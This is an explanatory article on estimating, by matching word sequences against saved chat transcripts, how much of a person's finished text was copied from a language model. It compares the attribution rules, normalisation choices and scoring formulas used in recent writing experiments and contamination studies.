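# Estimating how much of a person's text was copied from a language model by matching word sequences

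## What is being estimated, and from what records

An adoption score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of a finished text's wording came from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can compute it when they have both the text and the saved conversation between the writer and the model. They look for word sequences that occur in both and report the share of the text that matches.

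A writing experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a typical case. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) recruited 200 people online to write a short story of 250 to 350 words, and gave half of them a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini) beside the text editor. After a few minutes of planning, each person had up to 20 minutes to write. The 100 writers with a chatbot sent it 357 messages, and 91% of them asked for at least one complete draft. Suppose one of these writers finished a 300-word story after typing some sentences unaided, copying others whole from a draft, and reworking the rest until only fragments of the model's phrasing remained. The quantity to estimate is the share of the story's wording that came from the model. The story alone is not enough to determine this share, but the experimenters also kept every message between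 the writers and the chatbot.

### Submissions, transcripts, n-grams and matches

The finished story is the *submission*, the text whose origin is in question. The *transcript* is the saved record of the writer's prompts and the model's replies, in order. To compare them, a program breaks both into *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. With n = 3, the sentence "The lamp went out before midnight" contains four: "the lamp went", "lamp went out", "went out before" and "out before midnight". A text of W words contains W − n + 1 n-grams, because one begins at every word except the last n − 1. Jo and Raghavan used 10-grams for stories, and a 300-word story contains 291 of them.

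Suppose one of the model's replies contains "The lamp went out just after midnight." The 3-grams "the lamp went" and "lamp went out" occur in both the reply and the submission, so each is a *match*. The submission's other two 3-grams do not match, because any n-gram that spans an edit will differ from the reply. A match shows only that the same words appear in the same order in the submission and in a reply. Whether to attribute those words to the model is a separate decision. Under Jo and Raghavan's rule, it depends on whether the writer's own prompt already contained the sequence.

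The technique is much older than chatbots and comes from string search and plagiarism detection. Karp and Rabin found a fast way to locate a short string inside a long one by comparing numerical codes, or hashes, and Manber later applied hashing to whole collections of files. In 2003 Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, showed how to keep only a small subset of a document's hashes as its "fingerprint" and still catch at least part of every sufficiently long shared passage. They also reported on its use in MOSS, a service that looks for copied programming assignments. Around 2020 developers of language models applied n-gram comparison to their own training data to check whether questions from the tests they used had leaked into it, and this check is still routine. *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on a group of open-source models, lists 197,149 matches that the developers removed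 from their training data after a search for shared 8-grams. It also acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, cites both lines of work as models for a score that compares a writer's text with that writer's own chat log.

In the older uses, a match mostly prompts an action, such as a teacher inspecting the passage or an engineer deleting the document. Programs that compute a proportion still tend to use it to sort texts into categories. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), for example, labels a test item clean, suspicious or dirty by the share of its 50-character substrings that occur in a large corpus. An adoption score instead reports the proportion itself as the finding, so small errors in matching directly change the result.

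### When two sequences count as equal

A computer treats "Midnight," with a capital and a comma as a different string from "midnight", so most matching programs clean, or normalise, both texts before comparing them. The first requirement Schleimer and colleagues list for a copy detector is that extra spaces, capitals and punctuation should not affect the matches. Their example removes even the spaces between words, turning "A do run run run, a do run run" into "adorunrunrunadorunrun", and then cuts that string into sequences of five characters rather than sequences of words.

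A program can miss copies if it doesn't remove punctuation before comparing texts. Egyptologists use brackets as annotation marks in their translations, and *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) gives the example of "[Werde]" and "Werde", which match only after a program removes the punctuation. After this step, 16 of the study's 50 test sentences had a counterpart in the training data.

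Chatbot replies cause the same problem. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) found that Unicode dashes, regular line breaks and Markdown (a plain-text notation in which a pair of asterisks on each side makes a word bold) help distinguish language model output from human writing. A transcript may keep the asterisks while the writer's editor does not. A writer who retypes a sentence will probably use a straight apostrophe where the model used a curly one.

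Then there is tokenisation, the rule that fixes where one word ends and the next begins. Say the model's reply contains "Don’t go—not yet", with a curly apostrophe and an unspaced dash, and the submission contains "Don't go, not yet". After lowercasing, three simple rules give three different answers:

| Tokenisation rule | Submission | Model's reply | Submission 3-grams that match |
|---|---|---|---|
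| Split at spaces | don't · go, · not · yet | don’t · go—not · yet | 0 of 2 |
| Keep runs of letters and straight apostrophes | don't · go · not · yet | don · t · go · not · yet | 1 of 2 |
| Keep runs of letters, digits and underscores | don · t · go · not · yet | don · t · go · not · yet | 3 of 3 |

All three rules have some basis in current practice. Tabach lowercases the text and normalises whitespace. If the program then splits at spaces, the failures in the top row would remain. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, extract words as runs of letters and apostrophes, though they compare vocabularies rather than sequences. The rule in the bottom row comes from *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which applies it before searching training tasks for shared runs of 13 and 14 tokens.

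Jo and Raghavan define an n-gram as a sequence of n consecutive "natural language tokens" but give no rule for handling capitals, punctuation or apostrophes, so anyone who recomputes their score from the data they released has to choose one. This choice can have a modest effect on the score. In a 300-word story, a single mismatched apostrophe in the middle of a copied paragraph can stop ten of the 291 10-grams from matching, which lowers the matching share by more than three percentage points.

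### Plagiarism search and AI-text detection

Two more familiar tasks also produce a percentage. Plagiarism search compares a submission with a large collection of existing texts. Turnitin, a service that many universities use, reports a similarity index. Leeds Beckett University's *View Turnitin submissions and similarity reports* explains this index as the percentage of a text that resembles other submitted work and sources in Turnitin's database. A reply that a chatbot has just written for one person normally won't be in any such database, so a story copied whole from the chat may get a similarity index near zero. Conversely, a paragraph copied from a published novel can produce a high similarity index without adding to the adoption score, provided that the model never produced the paragraph.

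AI-text detection infers a likely origin from the style or probability of the submission alone, without a collection or transcript to compare it with. Turnitin also offers such a detector. Its *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view* warns that the detector's percentage is "different from and independent of the similarity score". *Style as a Confound* (2026) divides detectors into those that measure how predictable the words are, those that infer origin without special training from the probabilities language models assign to a text, and those that train a classifier on labelled examples.

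The classifier of Zhang and colleagues detects model-written text using only 97 features of punctuation, layout and markup. On benchmarks covering 17 language models, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.983, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. They note that simple normalisation of the text would largely defeat it. Exact matching relies on this kind of cleaning, which removes the evidence the classifier uses.

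However accurate it is, a detector's evidence is resemblance. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes detection as an inverse problem, in which one reasons backward from a fixed string of words to the process that produced it. If a human and a machine could each have produced the string, the string cannot reveal with certainty which of them did. Schnell states the limit precisely. For two equally likely sources, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

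½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 when no text could come from both. The bound applies to a given observation, and Schnell points out that a different observation makes for a different experiment. Adding a transcript changes the observation a great deal.

*PaLD* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2025) describes the detection method closest to an adoption score, one that estimates what fraction of a mixed text a model wrote. Lei, Hsu and Chen mask randomly chosen sentences in human texts and have GPT-4o fill the gaps, so that they know the true fraction in each text. They then record how a classifier's scores are distributed at each fraction. From a new text's score, they use Bayes' theorem to calculate the most probable fraction and an interval around it, such as 33 ± 12% for one illustrative passage. The accuracy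 of the estimate depends on how closely the new text resembles the artificial mixtures. An adoption score involves no such calibration, and readers can check it by looking up each matching sequence in a particular reply.

A detector's inference about where text came from can differ from the recorded origin. In a trial described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram rated a 2024 journal article 93% human, although the article attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. The article also contains editorial material, so a high human share is possible, but some of the attributed passages were in segments that Pangram classified as human with high confidence. In other trials, unchanged sentences were classified differently when the text around them changed. Surrounding text cannot affect an n-gram match, which depends only on the n words and the transcript.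 These trials do not establish an error rate for Pangram. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses Pangram to measure the AI-generated fraction of student essays, and cites an evaluation that put its error rate close to zero.

### What the transcript adds, and what it leaves out

With a transcript, the search for a source covers only the few replies that this writer received, not everything a model might have written. Those replies are available word for word, so a plain, clumsy or eccentric phrase counts as a match as readily as a polished one, and nobody has to judge whether it sounds like a chatbot.

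The transcript also records the order in which words appeared. If "my father's brass compass" appears in a prompt, then in the model's reply, and finally in the story, the writer supplied the phrase and the model repeated it. If the phrase appears in the reply but in no earlier message, the more natural explanation is that the writer borrowed it from the model. The story and the reply match in both cases, so comparing only those two texts can't tell the cases apart.

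All of this assumes that the transcript is complete. Jo and Raghavan used a text editor that rejected text pasted from outside the window, and their software ended the session of anyone who repeatedly left full-screen mode. They concede that a determined participant could still have consulted a second device. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 participants for using outside tools. A gap in the record tends to lower the score because model text from an unlogged source looks like the writer's own. In Tabach's experiment, 6 of 41 documents had an overlap score at or near zero, and one of the six came from a session where a software fault had left no reply on record.

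A transcript records the conversation but not what happened in the text editor, so Jo and Raghavan also saved a snapshot of each draft every five seconds.

### Adoption of wording and adoption of a tool

Here, "adoption" refers to a property of a text. Elsewhere it often means that people have taken up a technology, as when a company reports how many of its staff use a chatbot. Welzel and Vincent make the same distinction and define adoption as the incorporation of AI output into a participant's written response. Their definition covers structure, meaning and sentiment as well as wording, whereas n-gram scores, which rely on exact matching, measure only wording.

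People can easily use a chatbot without copying much of its text. In the story experiment, writers with below-median adoption scores still sent the chatbot almost three prompts each on average. Measuring use therefore requires a different count. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* counts prompts and separate conversations, apart from its measure of the essays.

Reused wording can be recorded in more than one way. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) logs copy-and-paste events and traces the pasted fragments into the essay. Separately, it pairs each essay sentence with the reply sentence that shares the most words with it, and adds up the shared words. If a participant retypes a reply, the log shows no paste event, but the essay still shares many words with the reply.

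A high score also doesn't measure how much thought went into the exchange. Tabach gives the example of two writers who get the same overlap score because each pastes in a reply unchanged. One asked for a single draft and took it, while the other first spent ten minutes working with the chatbot on tone and length.

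## How the rule assigns a sequence to the model or the writer

Jo and Raghavan use the order of the messages in the transcript to decide whether the model gets credit for a match. For each n-gram of the submission, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Search every model reply in the transcript for the n-gram. If no reply contains it, the model gets no credit.
2. If at least one reply contains it, find the earliest such reply.
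3. Take the prompt that produced this reply and search it for the same n-gram.
4. If the prompt contains the n-gram, the model gets no credit, because the writer supplied the words. If the prompt lacks it, the model gets the credit.

Let k be the number of the first reply that contains the n-gram. The rule assigns the n-gram to the model if and only if such a reply exists and prompt k does not contain the n-gram.

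Jo and Raghavan call the two possible outcomes "AI-attributable" and "not AI-attributable". The second is the default. It covers sequences that the writer demonstrably typed into a prompt and any sequence that no reply contains, whether the writer invented it, remembered it from a novel or got it from a different chatbot.

### Why the steps are there

Writers often draw on more than one reply. A participant in the story experiment described taking "some material from each of two drafts" before editing it, and a search of a single draft would miss part of that copying. Tabach's overlap score has this weakness because it compares the submission with one reply at a time and keeps the highest result. If a writer copies half of a text from one draft and half from another, the text scores only about 0.5 on the three-word measure, although all of it was copied.

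The earliest-reply step has a precedent in research on who wrote each part of a Wikipedia article, which can go through thousands of revisions. *Attributing Authorship of Revisioned Content* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2013) proposed "earliest plausible attribution". This method compares the newest revision with all previous ones, keeps the matches that are too rare to be coincidences, and assigns each word to the oldest revision compatible with those matches. Comparing each revision only with the one before it would be simpler, but if a vandal emptied a page and another editor restored it, that method would attribute the whole article to the restorer. In the paper's Wikipedia data, the two methods differed in over 75% of the attribution, mainly because of this kind of vandalism.

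A later program, WikiWho, also compares each revision with all its predecessors. It attributes 95% of the words in the English Wikipedia correctly, according to *TokTrack* (2017), a dataset that uses WikiWho to trace them. People don't vandalize chat transcripts, so the 75% figure does not apply to them. But text does disappear and return in chats, for instance when a writer cuts a paragraph from the first draft and later asks for it again.

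The prompt check is necessary because chatbots repeat what people send them. In the story experiment, 38% of the requests asked for edits such as condensing or restructuring, and the reply to such a request normally repeats much of the passage. Tabach's score does not account for prompts, so a writer who pasted a finished essay into the chat, asked for a spelling check and submitted the corrected version would score close to 1, as would someone who asked the chatbot for an essay and submitted it.

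Searching for sequences of exactly n words also finds longer copied passages, because any longer shared passage is a chain of overlapping n-grams. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky proved the corresponding result for their own method. If a match must have at least some minimum length, matches of exactly that length produce the same attribution as matches of every length. Using a single length also takes little computation, because a program can store each n-gram of the replies with the number of the first reply that contains it, and then go through the submission once.

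### A short transcript, worked through

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot to continue a story that begins "My grandmother kept bees behind the chapel." The first reply repeats this sentence and adds "Every spring she whispered their names." The writer pastes the added sentence into a second prompt and asks for a sadder version. The second reply is "Every spring she whispered their names until the hives fell silent." The writer then submits this text:

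"My grandmother kept bees behind the chapel. Every spring she whispered their names until the winter I left."

It has 18 words and therefore sixteen 3-grams. With n = 3, and after the removal of capitals and punctuation, the rule gives these results:

| 3-grams of the submission | Number | Earliest reply | In the prompt for that reply? | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my grandmother kept" to "behind the chapel" | 5 | first | yes | no |
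| "the chapel every" and "chapel every spring" | 2 | first | no | yes |
| "every spring she" to "whispered their names" | 4 | first | no | yes |
| "their names until" and "names until the" | 2 | second | no | yes |
| "until the winter" to "winter I left" | 3 | none | – | no |

The rule assigns 8 of the 16 sequences to the model, a score of 0.5. The prompt check correctly keeps the writer's opening sentence out of the score. Assigning "the chapel every" to the model is more questionable, because two of its three words come from the writer's sentence. The model is credited because the writer's prompt ended at "chapel", so the three words first appeared together in the reply. Such mixed sequences are few when n = 3, but they become a serious problem when n is larger.

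### Text that returns later in the conversation

In this example, the second prompt contains a sentence that the model wrote and the writer pasted back. The rule correctly credits the model, because "Every spring she" first occurs in the first reply and is not in the first prompt. A program that used the latest matching reply would find the sentence in the second prompt and credit the writer, lowering the score from 0.5 to 0.25. People often paste text back when they revise a draft over several messages, so without the earliest-reply step, the model's wording could be counted as theirs just because they asked for another revision.

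The rule is less reliable when the model doesn't use the writer's words until a later reply. Suppose the writer's first prompt had also contained the sentence "The smoker still hangs by the door", with a request to save it for the ending. The first reply leaves it out. The second prompt asks for the ending, and the second reply uses the sentence word for word. Because the sentence first appears in the second reply, the rule checks only the second prompt, doesn't find it there, and assigns all five of its 3-grams to the model. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation with each new message, so a writer has no reason to repeat a sentence when asking the model to use it.

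The fix is to search all the prompts up to and including the one that produced the earliest matching reply. This treats prompts and replies as a single history and credits whoever used the sequence first, as de Alfaro and Shavlovsky do with the revisions of an article. The search must stop at that prompt, because otherwise it would find replies pasted into later prompts and credit them to the writer. This change can only reduce the number of sequences credited to the model, so the score stays the same or falls.

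The wider search adds almost no computing time, since Jo and Raghavan allowed at most 15 prompts per session. It can reduce accuracy, because a larger body of prompt text is more likely to contain a short sequence by chance, and the rule then assigns that sequence to the writer even though the model did not take it from them. This hardly matters for ten-word sequences but can matter for three-word ones. The wider search also makes the rule more likely to credit the writer with wording in an early prompt that they did not compose.

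### Text that the prompts do not show

A writer may type a sentence into the story and never send it to the chatbot. If a later reply contains the same sequence, the rule assigns it to the model, because it appears in a reply but not in any prompt. In Jo and Raghavan's interface the editor and the chat box were separate, so such a match would usually be a coincidence, and ten-word sequences seldom match by chance unless they are stock phrases.

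Participants outlined their characters, setting and plot before they had access to the chatbot, and the outline stayed on the screen while they wrote. This made it a little more likely that the chatbot would produce some wording the writer had already used, because someone could copy a line of the outline into the story and then describe the same event loosely in a prompt.

The problem is much larger in tools where the model reads the document directly. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) lists several such tools, including Agent Mode in Microsoft Word and coding assistants that people also use on local documents. A writer can type "tighten the second paragraph" without including the paragraph in the prompt. If the saved prompt contains only those four words and the reply contains the whole revised paragraph, the prompt check finds none of the writer's original wording. Every sufficiently long sequence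 that the model left unchanged then counts as the model's.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the recorded context. It examines a different kind of score, which estimates the human share of a text from how much the prompt helps a language model predict it. Amin, Lu and Yin asked models to include eight random codes in news articles, then scored the same articles with the full prompt and with the codes removed from the prompt. For one model, the average human share was 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 without the codes. N-gram matching works differently, and I would not expect eight codes to change its result that much. But an incomplete prompt shifts its result in the same direction, because words that the writer supplied look like the model's.

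The rule could account for unsent text by searching the editor's saved states as well as the prompts. Jo and Raghavan's snapshots, up to 240 in a 20-minute session, would allow this, although their attribution rule uses only the transcript. An extended rule would not attribute an n-gram to the model if it appeared in any snapshot taken before the first reply containing it. Text pasted from the chat would not be mistaken for the writer's own, because no reply before that snapshot contains the sequence. The outline could be searched too, and is even better evidence because participants wrote it before the chatbot was available and could not paste anything into it.

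The repair requires data from an editor that saves snapshots and shares a common clock with the chat, so someone who has only an exported conversation can't use the repair. The snapshots also don't establish where the writer found the words. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky point out that even when every editing action is visible, an observer cannot be sure whether a person is retyping a passage, copying it from paper or coming up with the same words independently.

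The opposite error, crediting the writer with a model's text, occurs when a prompt contains text from another model. For example, a writer might generate a paragraph with a second chatbot, paste it into the logged conversation and ask for comments. The rule then credits the writer with each sentence of the paragraph, either because the reply doesn't repeat it and there is no match, or because the reply does repeat it but the prompt check finds that it was already in the prompt. Amin and colleagues observe that typed and pasted prompts look identical in the record, which is one example of a general limit on transcript evidence. They add that this can happen without cheating, since ordinary prompts also contain templates and retrieved passages.

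Jo and Raghavan's editor reduced this risk by blocking text pasted from elsewhere. Outside a controlled experiment, the solution is a process record that covers the other tools too. Amin and colleagues suggest authenticated interaction logs, revision histories and content credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made. Someone has to set these up before the writing begins, and the risk returns if the record for any one tool has a gap. A log of paste events alone would show that a paragraph arrived all at once, but not who composed it. Asking the writers afterwards is easier but less reliable. *Who Asked for This?* cites evidence that people misremember whether text came from themselves or from an AI, especially after they have mixed the two.

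### When the model polishes the writer's sentence

The failures so far come from looking in too few places. A complete record would not prevent the next one, which arises from the n-grams themselves. Suppose a writer sends the chatbot this 20-word sentence and asks for a light edit:

"On the morning of the storm my older brother carried the radio down to the harbour and waited for news."

The model changes only the tenth word, from "carried" to "lugged", and the writer submits the result. The model has supplied one word in twenty, or 5%.

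With n = 10, the edited sentence contains 11 n-grams. Ten of them include "lugged", the tenth word, because any ten-word sequence that starts at or before that word includes it. These ten occur in the reply but not in the prompt, so the rule assigns them to the model. It assigns the remaining sequence, "the radio down to the harbour and waited for news", to the writer because it doesn't contain the changed word. The model is therefore credited with 10 of 11 sequences, or 91%.

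With n = 3, the sentence contains 18 n-grams, and only "older brother lugged", "brother lugged the" and "lugged the radio" include the new word. The model gets 3 of 18, or 17%. In general, a changed word that is far enough from both ends of a sentence of W words lies in n of its W − n + 1 n-grams, so the share credited to the model is

n / (W − n + 1)

A larger n raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. For the same sentence, n = 5 gives 5 of 16, or 31%.

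A longer n makes the rule stricter about accepting a match in the model's replies but weaker at protecting the writer's own words once a match exists. Jo and Raghavan describe n-gram matching as conservative because it counts only near-verbatim reuse. That is true of the search through the replies, where longer sequences are harder to find, so the rule credits less text to the model. But the prompt check also searches for an exact sequence, and when it misses a longer one, the rule credits more text to the model.

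The effect is easier to see in a whole story. Take a 300-word story by a human writer in which the model replaces every tenth word, and compare it with a 300-word story by the model in which the writer replaces every tenth word by hand:

| How the text came about | Words supplied by the model | Score with n = 3 | Score with n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model edits the writer's story | 10% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
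| The writer edits the model's story | 90% | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Any ten consecutive words include exactly one replacement. When the model made the replacements, all 291 10-grams occur in its reply and none in the prompt. When the writer made them, no 10-gram occurs in any reply. With n = 10, the rule therefore assigns every 10-gram to whoever edited last, and the scores rank the two stories in the wrong order. With n = 3, the scores are still off by 20 percentage points, but the order is right.

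Real edits are less evenly spaced, and long untouched passages would make both results less extreme. It is hard to tell how many stories in the experiment this affected. Editing requests were common, but most writers with a chatbot had also asked for a full draft, and many of the edits may have been to the model's own text. In that case, crediting the model is mostly right. How often this problem can arise also depends on the task. In a second experiment by Jo and Raghavan, on product pitches, only 7.1% of requests were for edits.

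### Comparing word by word

Searching earlier prompts or editor snapshots doesn't correct the error in the polished sentence, because "brother lugged the" was not in any of them. Correcting it requires changing what the program compares. The program can align the reply with the prompt and credit the model only with the new words, instead of checking whether the prompt already contained a whole n-gram.

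De Alfaro and Shavlovsky's method works this way because it assigns an origin to each word. If we treat the prompt as the first revision and the reply as the second, the first nine words of the polished sentence match the prompt in one run and the last ten match it in another. With a minimum run of three words, both runs go to the writer and the model gets only "lugged", 1 word of 20. With a minimum of ten, the nine-word run is too short to count, so the model gets the first ten words, or 50%. That is still well below the 91% the n-gram rule gives with the same length.

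The rule still needs a minimum sequence length. Without one, a program would match every "the" in an entirely new sentence to some "the" in the prompt and credit it to the writer. Setting this minimum is therefore a similar problem to choosing n, though a poor choice distorts the estimate less.

Alignment also becomes uncertain as the edits get heavier. *Who Asked for This?* notes that when one prompt combines several intentions, their effects can be so intertwined and the changes so drastic that comparing versions no longer shows which revised word came from which original word. If the model merges three of the writer's sentences into two and reverses their order, several alignments may be equally reasonable but can give different scores.

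Some of this difficulty goes away if the unit is the sentence. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, follows sentences through the history of the French Wikipedia and gives each a permanent identifier. A reworded sentence keeps its identifier if it is similar enough to the old one, so that a corrected typo does not look like a deletion followed by an addition. The program measures the distance between two sentences as

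d = 1 − 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the number of matching characters and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the sentences. It treats them as the same sentence if d is at most 0.5. In one of Joubert's examples, an editor changes "un principe politique" to "une idéologie politique" at the end of a short sentence. The distance is 0.14, and the program records an update to the existing sentence. The polished sentence about the radio would likewise remain the writer's, with a note that the model had revised it.

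Someone has to choose the threshold, however, and 0.5 is lenient. Two sentences of equal length pass if half their characters match, which leaves room for substantial rewriting. This leniency is reasonable for an encyclopedia's history, but an adoption score with the same threshold could credit the writer with sentences that the model had largely reworded.

Jo and Raghavan use their own sentence-level variant as a robustness check. It converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two sentences as matching if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.85. The program still finds the first reply with a matching sentence and then looks for a match in the corresponding prompt. Because the prompt check now allows as much variation as the search through the replies, a sentence from the prompt would very probably still be assigned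 to the writer if the model changed one word. The same would be true if the model reworded the whole sentence but kept its meaning, and the score would then count none of the model's wording.

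## Turning matches into a percentage

Once the rule has assigned every n-gram to the model or the writer, the researcher still has to turn the result into a percentage. Jo and Raghavan define that percentage in two ways in the same paper. In the main text it is the *n-gram share*:

attributed n-grams / all n-grams, or attributed n-grams / (W − n + 1)

In an appendix that sets out the method more formally, it is the *word coverage*:

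words inside attributed n-grams / all words, or words inside attributed n-grams / W

They use the letter A for both and do not say which formula produced the scores they report. The two formulas give the same result if the rule attributes every n-gram, or none, to the model. Otherwise, for any n above 1, the n-gram share is lower.

A run of L copied words contains only L − n + 1 n-grams. With n = 10, a run of ten copied words contains one 10-gram and a run of eleven contains two, so one more copied word doubles the count of sequences but raises the count of words by only a tenth. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about 8-grams. It compares ways of measuring how much of a test question had leaked into a model's training data, and one of them scores a nine-token passage twice as high as an eight-token passage.

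### What ten small edits do

A 300-word story that a writer has copied whole from one reply contains 291 n-grams when n = 10. The writer then replaces ten single words, leaving at least ten unchanged words between replacements and at both ends of the text. Each replaced word lies in ten 10-grams, so 100 of the 291 no longer match, and the n-gram share is 191/291, or 66%. But all 290 unchanged words still lie in matching sequences, so the word coverage is 290/300, or 97%.

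For r replacements of this kind, the formulas become

n-gram share = 1 − rn / (W − n + 1)

word coverage = 1 − r / W

Each replacement costs 3.4 percentage points under the first formula and 0.3 under the second.

The n-gram share also depends on where the edits fall. If the ten replaced words are consecutive and in the middle of the story, they stop only 19 of the 10-grams from matching, and the share is 93% instead of 66%. The coverage is 97% either way. Replacing the first word stops only one 10-gram from matching. Reordering copied sentences without changing any words stops up to nine 10-grams from matching at each new join, but the coverage stays at 100% if every sentence has at least ten words.

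Two stories can therefore have the same n-gram share of 66% even though very different amounts were copied. Suppose a second writer copies 200 words in one block and writes the other 100. The block contains 191 10-grams, the same number that remained after the first writer's ten replacements. Word coverage is 97% for the first story, where the writer changed only ten words, and 67% for the second, where the writer wrote a third of the text.

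Both formulas fail when the edits are too close together. In the earlier story with every tenth word replaced by hand, 90% of the words are still the model's, but word coverage and the n-gram share are both 0. Word coverage drops abruptly, from 91% with 26 evenly spaced replacements to 0 with 30, which is one at every tenth word. The n-gram share is already down to 11% with 26 replacements.

Word coverage is the better measure of how much wording came from the model, as long as the copied runs are longer than n words. The n-gram share depends on both how much was copied and how continuous the copied text is.

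### Words that belong to two sequences

The prompt check creates a separate problem for word coverage, because a word can lie in one n-gram that the rule gives to the model and in another that it gives to the writer. In the 20-word sentence about the radio, the model changed only "carried" to "lugged", so its true share is 5%. With n = 10, the rule gives the model 10 of the 11 sequences, for an n-gram share of 91%. These 10 sequences cover the first 19 words, so the word coverage is 95%, even further from the true share.

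However, nine of those 19 words also lie in the one sequence that the rule attributes to the writer. A program that counts these shared words as the writer's attributes only ten of the 20 words, or 50%, to the model. Jo and Raghavan define the numerator as the number of attributable tokens and do not say how to treat a token that could be attributed to either source, so both figures fit their formula. This overlap can occur wherever text from a prompt adjoins text from the model, and with n = 10 it can affect up to nine of the writer's words on each side of the join.

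### Flags, Jaccard scores and longest runs

Researchers studying leaked test questions faced a similar choice of formulas earlier. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into three kinds, which they call binary, Jaccard and token overlap. Their example is the 12-word sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". Suppose three of its ten 3-grams match: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". The binary score is 1 because at least one 3-gram matches. The Jaccard score is 3/10. The token overlap is 7/12 because the matching 3-grams cover seven of the 12 words.

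Token overlap is another name for word coverage. A binary score is a yes/no flag that is very sensitive to small amounts of copying. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a writing experiment, searched finished essays for wording from a set of assigned readings. Among essays that an AI wrote alone, the match rate was 74.0%, but mean coverage was only 2.03%, compared with 4.88% for essays that people wrote without AI. If the match rate counts essays with at least one match, as the term suggests, most of the AI essays reused some wording from the readings, but usually very little.

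What Zhang, Klyman and colleagues call Jaccard overlap is the n-gram share, since it divides by the n-grams of the examined text alone. The usual Jaccard score divides by the n-grams that occur in either text:

n-grams in both texts / n-grams in at least one of them

This makes the score depend on the length of both texts. A writer who copies a 300-word story from a 600-word reply gets 291/591, or 49%, although every word of the story comes from the reply. If the program pools the replies, a longer conversation lowers the score further. Someone who asks for ten different 300-word drafts and submits one unchanged would get 10%. A Jaccard score is suitable for measuring how similar two texts are, but not for measuring how much of one comes from the other.

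Another option is to find the longest run that the submission shares with a reply and divide its length by the length of the submission. This identifies a single large paste, but one edit in the middle of the paste can halve the score. The table shows all these measures for four 300-word stories, each compared with one 300-word reply. Every measure except the longest run uses n = 10.

| How the story came about | Words copied | Any match | n-gram share | Word coverage | Jaccard | Longest run |
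|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied whole, ten evenly spaced words replaced | 97% | yes | 66% | 97% | 49% | 9% |
| 200 words copied in one block, the rest new | 67% | yes | 66% | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Copied whole, every tenth word replaced | 90% | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Ten separate ten-word phrases copied, the rest new | 33% | yes | 3% | 33% | 2% | 3% |

Singh and colleagues found the longest run the most useful of these measures for detecting leaked benchmark questions. For each measure, they compared a model's result on a whole benchmark with its result on the questions that the measure left unflagged. The longest run revealed a statistically significant advantage from leaked questions in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, against 37 for the n-gram share and 36 for token overlap. This ranking doesn't carry over to adoption scores. A test question may share short phrases with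 many unrelated documents without giving the model any real help, and the longest run leaves most of those phrases out. But if a writer copies three separate passages from a chatbot, an adoption score should count all three, and the longest run counts only one.

The near tie between n-gram share and token overlap doesn't carry over to an adoption score either. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the scoring methods in this field as threshold-based, and Singh and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each measure, model and benchmark. A measure that gives consistently lower numbers can then work just as well with a lower threshold, but an adoption score has no threshold to adjust. The difference between the measures also matters when the threshold is fixed. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues label a test item "dirty" at a token overlap of 0.8 or more,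 and the story with ten replaced words would reach 0.8 on word coverage but not on n-gram share.

Two variations change how matches are counted. The first, which Singh and colleagues also tested, is a "skip budget" that lets a match continue past a few substituted words. It would join the runs in the first story of the table, but with a minimum run of ten words it would still find no match in the third, because the program needs an exact run of that length to start from. The second variation weights each n-gram by its rarity. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds up the inverse document frequencies of the matching n-grams, so sequences that appear in fewer documents count for more. In an adoption score, this would reduce the influence of stock phrases, but the result would no longer be a percentage of the words.

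### Tabach's maximum of three measures

Tabach combines several of these ideas. Let S be the submission and A a single reply. T₃ is the set of three-word sequences in a text, and the vertical bars around S or A give its length in characters. The three measures are

t = |T₃(S) ∩ T₃(A)| / |T₃(S)|

ℓ = L / |S|

r = 2M / (|S| + |A|)

L is the length of the longest run of characters that S and A share, and M is the total length of all the separate runs that a matching program finds in both. The first measure is an n-gram share with n = 3, the second is a longest-run score, and the third compares the texts as wholes. The overlap score is the largest of the three for a given reply, and then the largest of those results over all the replies:

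overlap score = max over all replies A of max(t, ℓ, r)

The third measure, r, can detect copying in edited text that the other measures miss. If a writer replaces every third word of a copied text, no three-word sequence survives and the longest matching run is about two words, but r is still roughly two-thirds.

Taking a maximum raises the score, because the result can never be lower than any of its parts. If one measure comes out too low, another usually replaces it, but if one comes out too high, it becomes the score. Each further reply adds another chance of a high value, so a long conversation can raise the score even when the writer takes nothing more from it. Tabach calls the maximum "the conservative choice" because a writer cannot easily lower it by rearranging or lightly rewording the text. Jo and Raghavan use "conservative" for a method that tends to undercount, whereas Tabach's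 maximum tends to overestimate how much a person copied.

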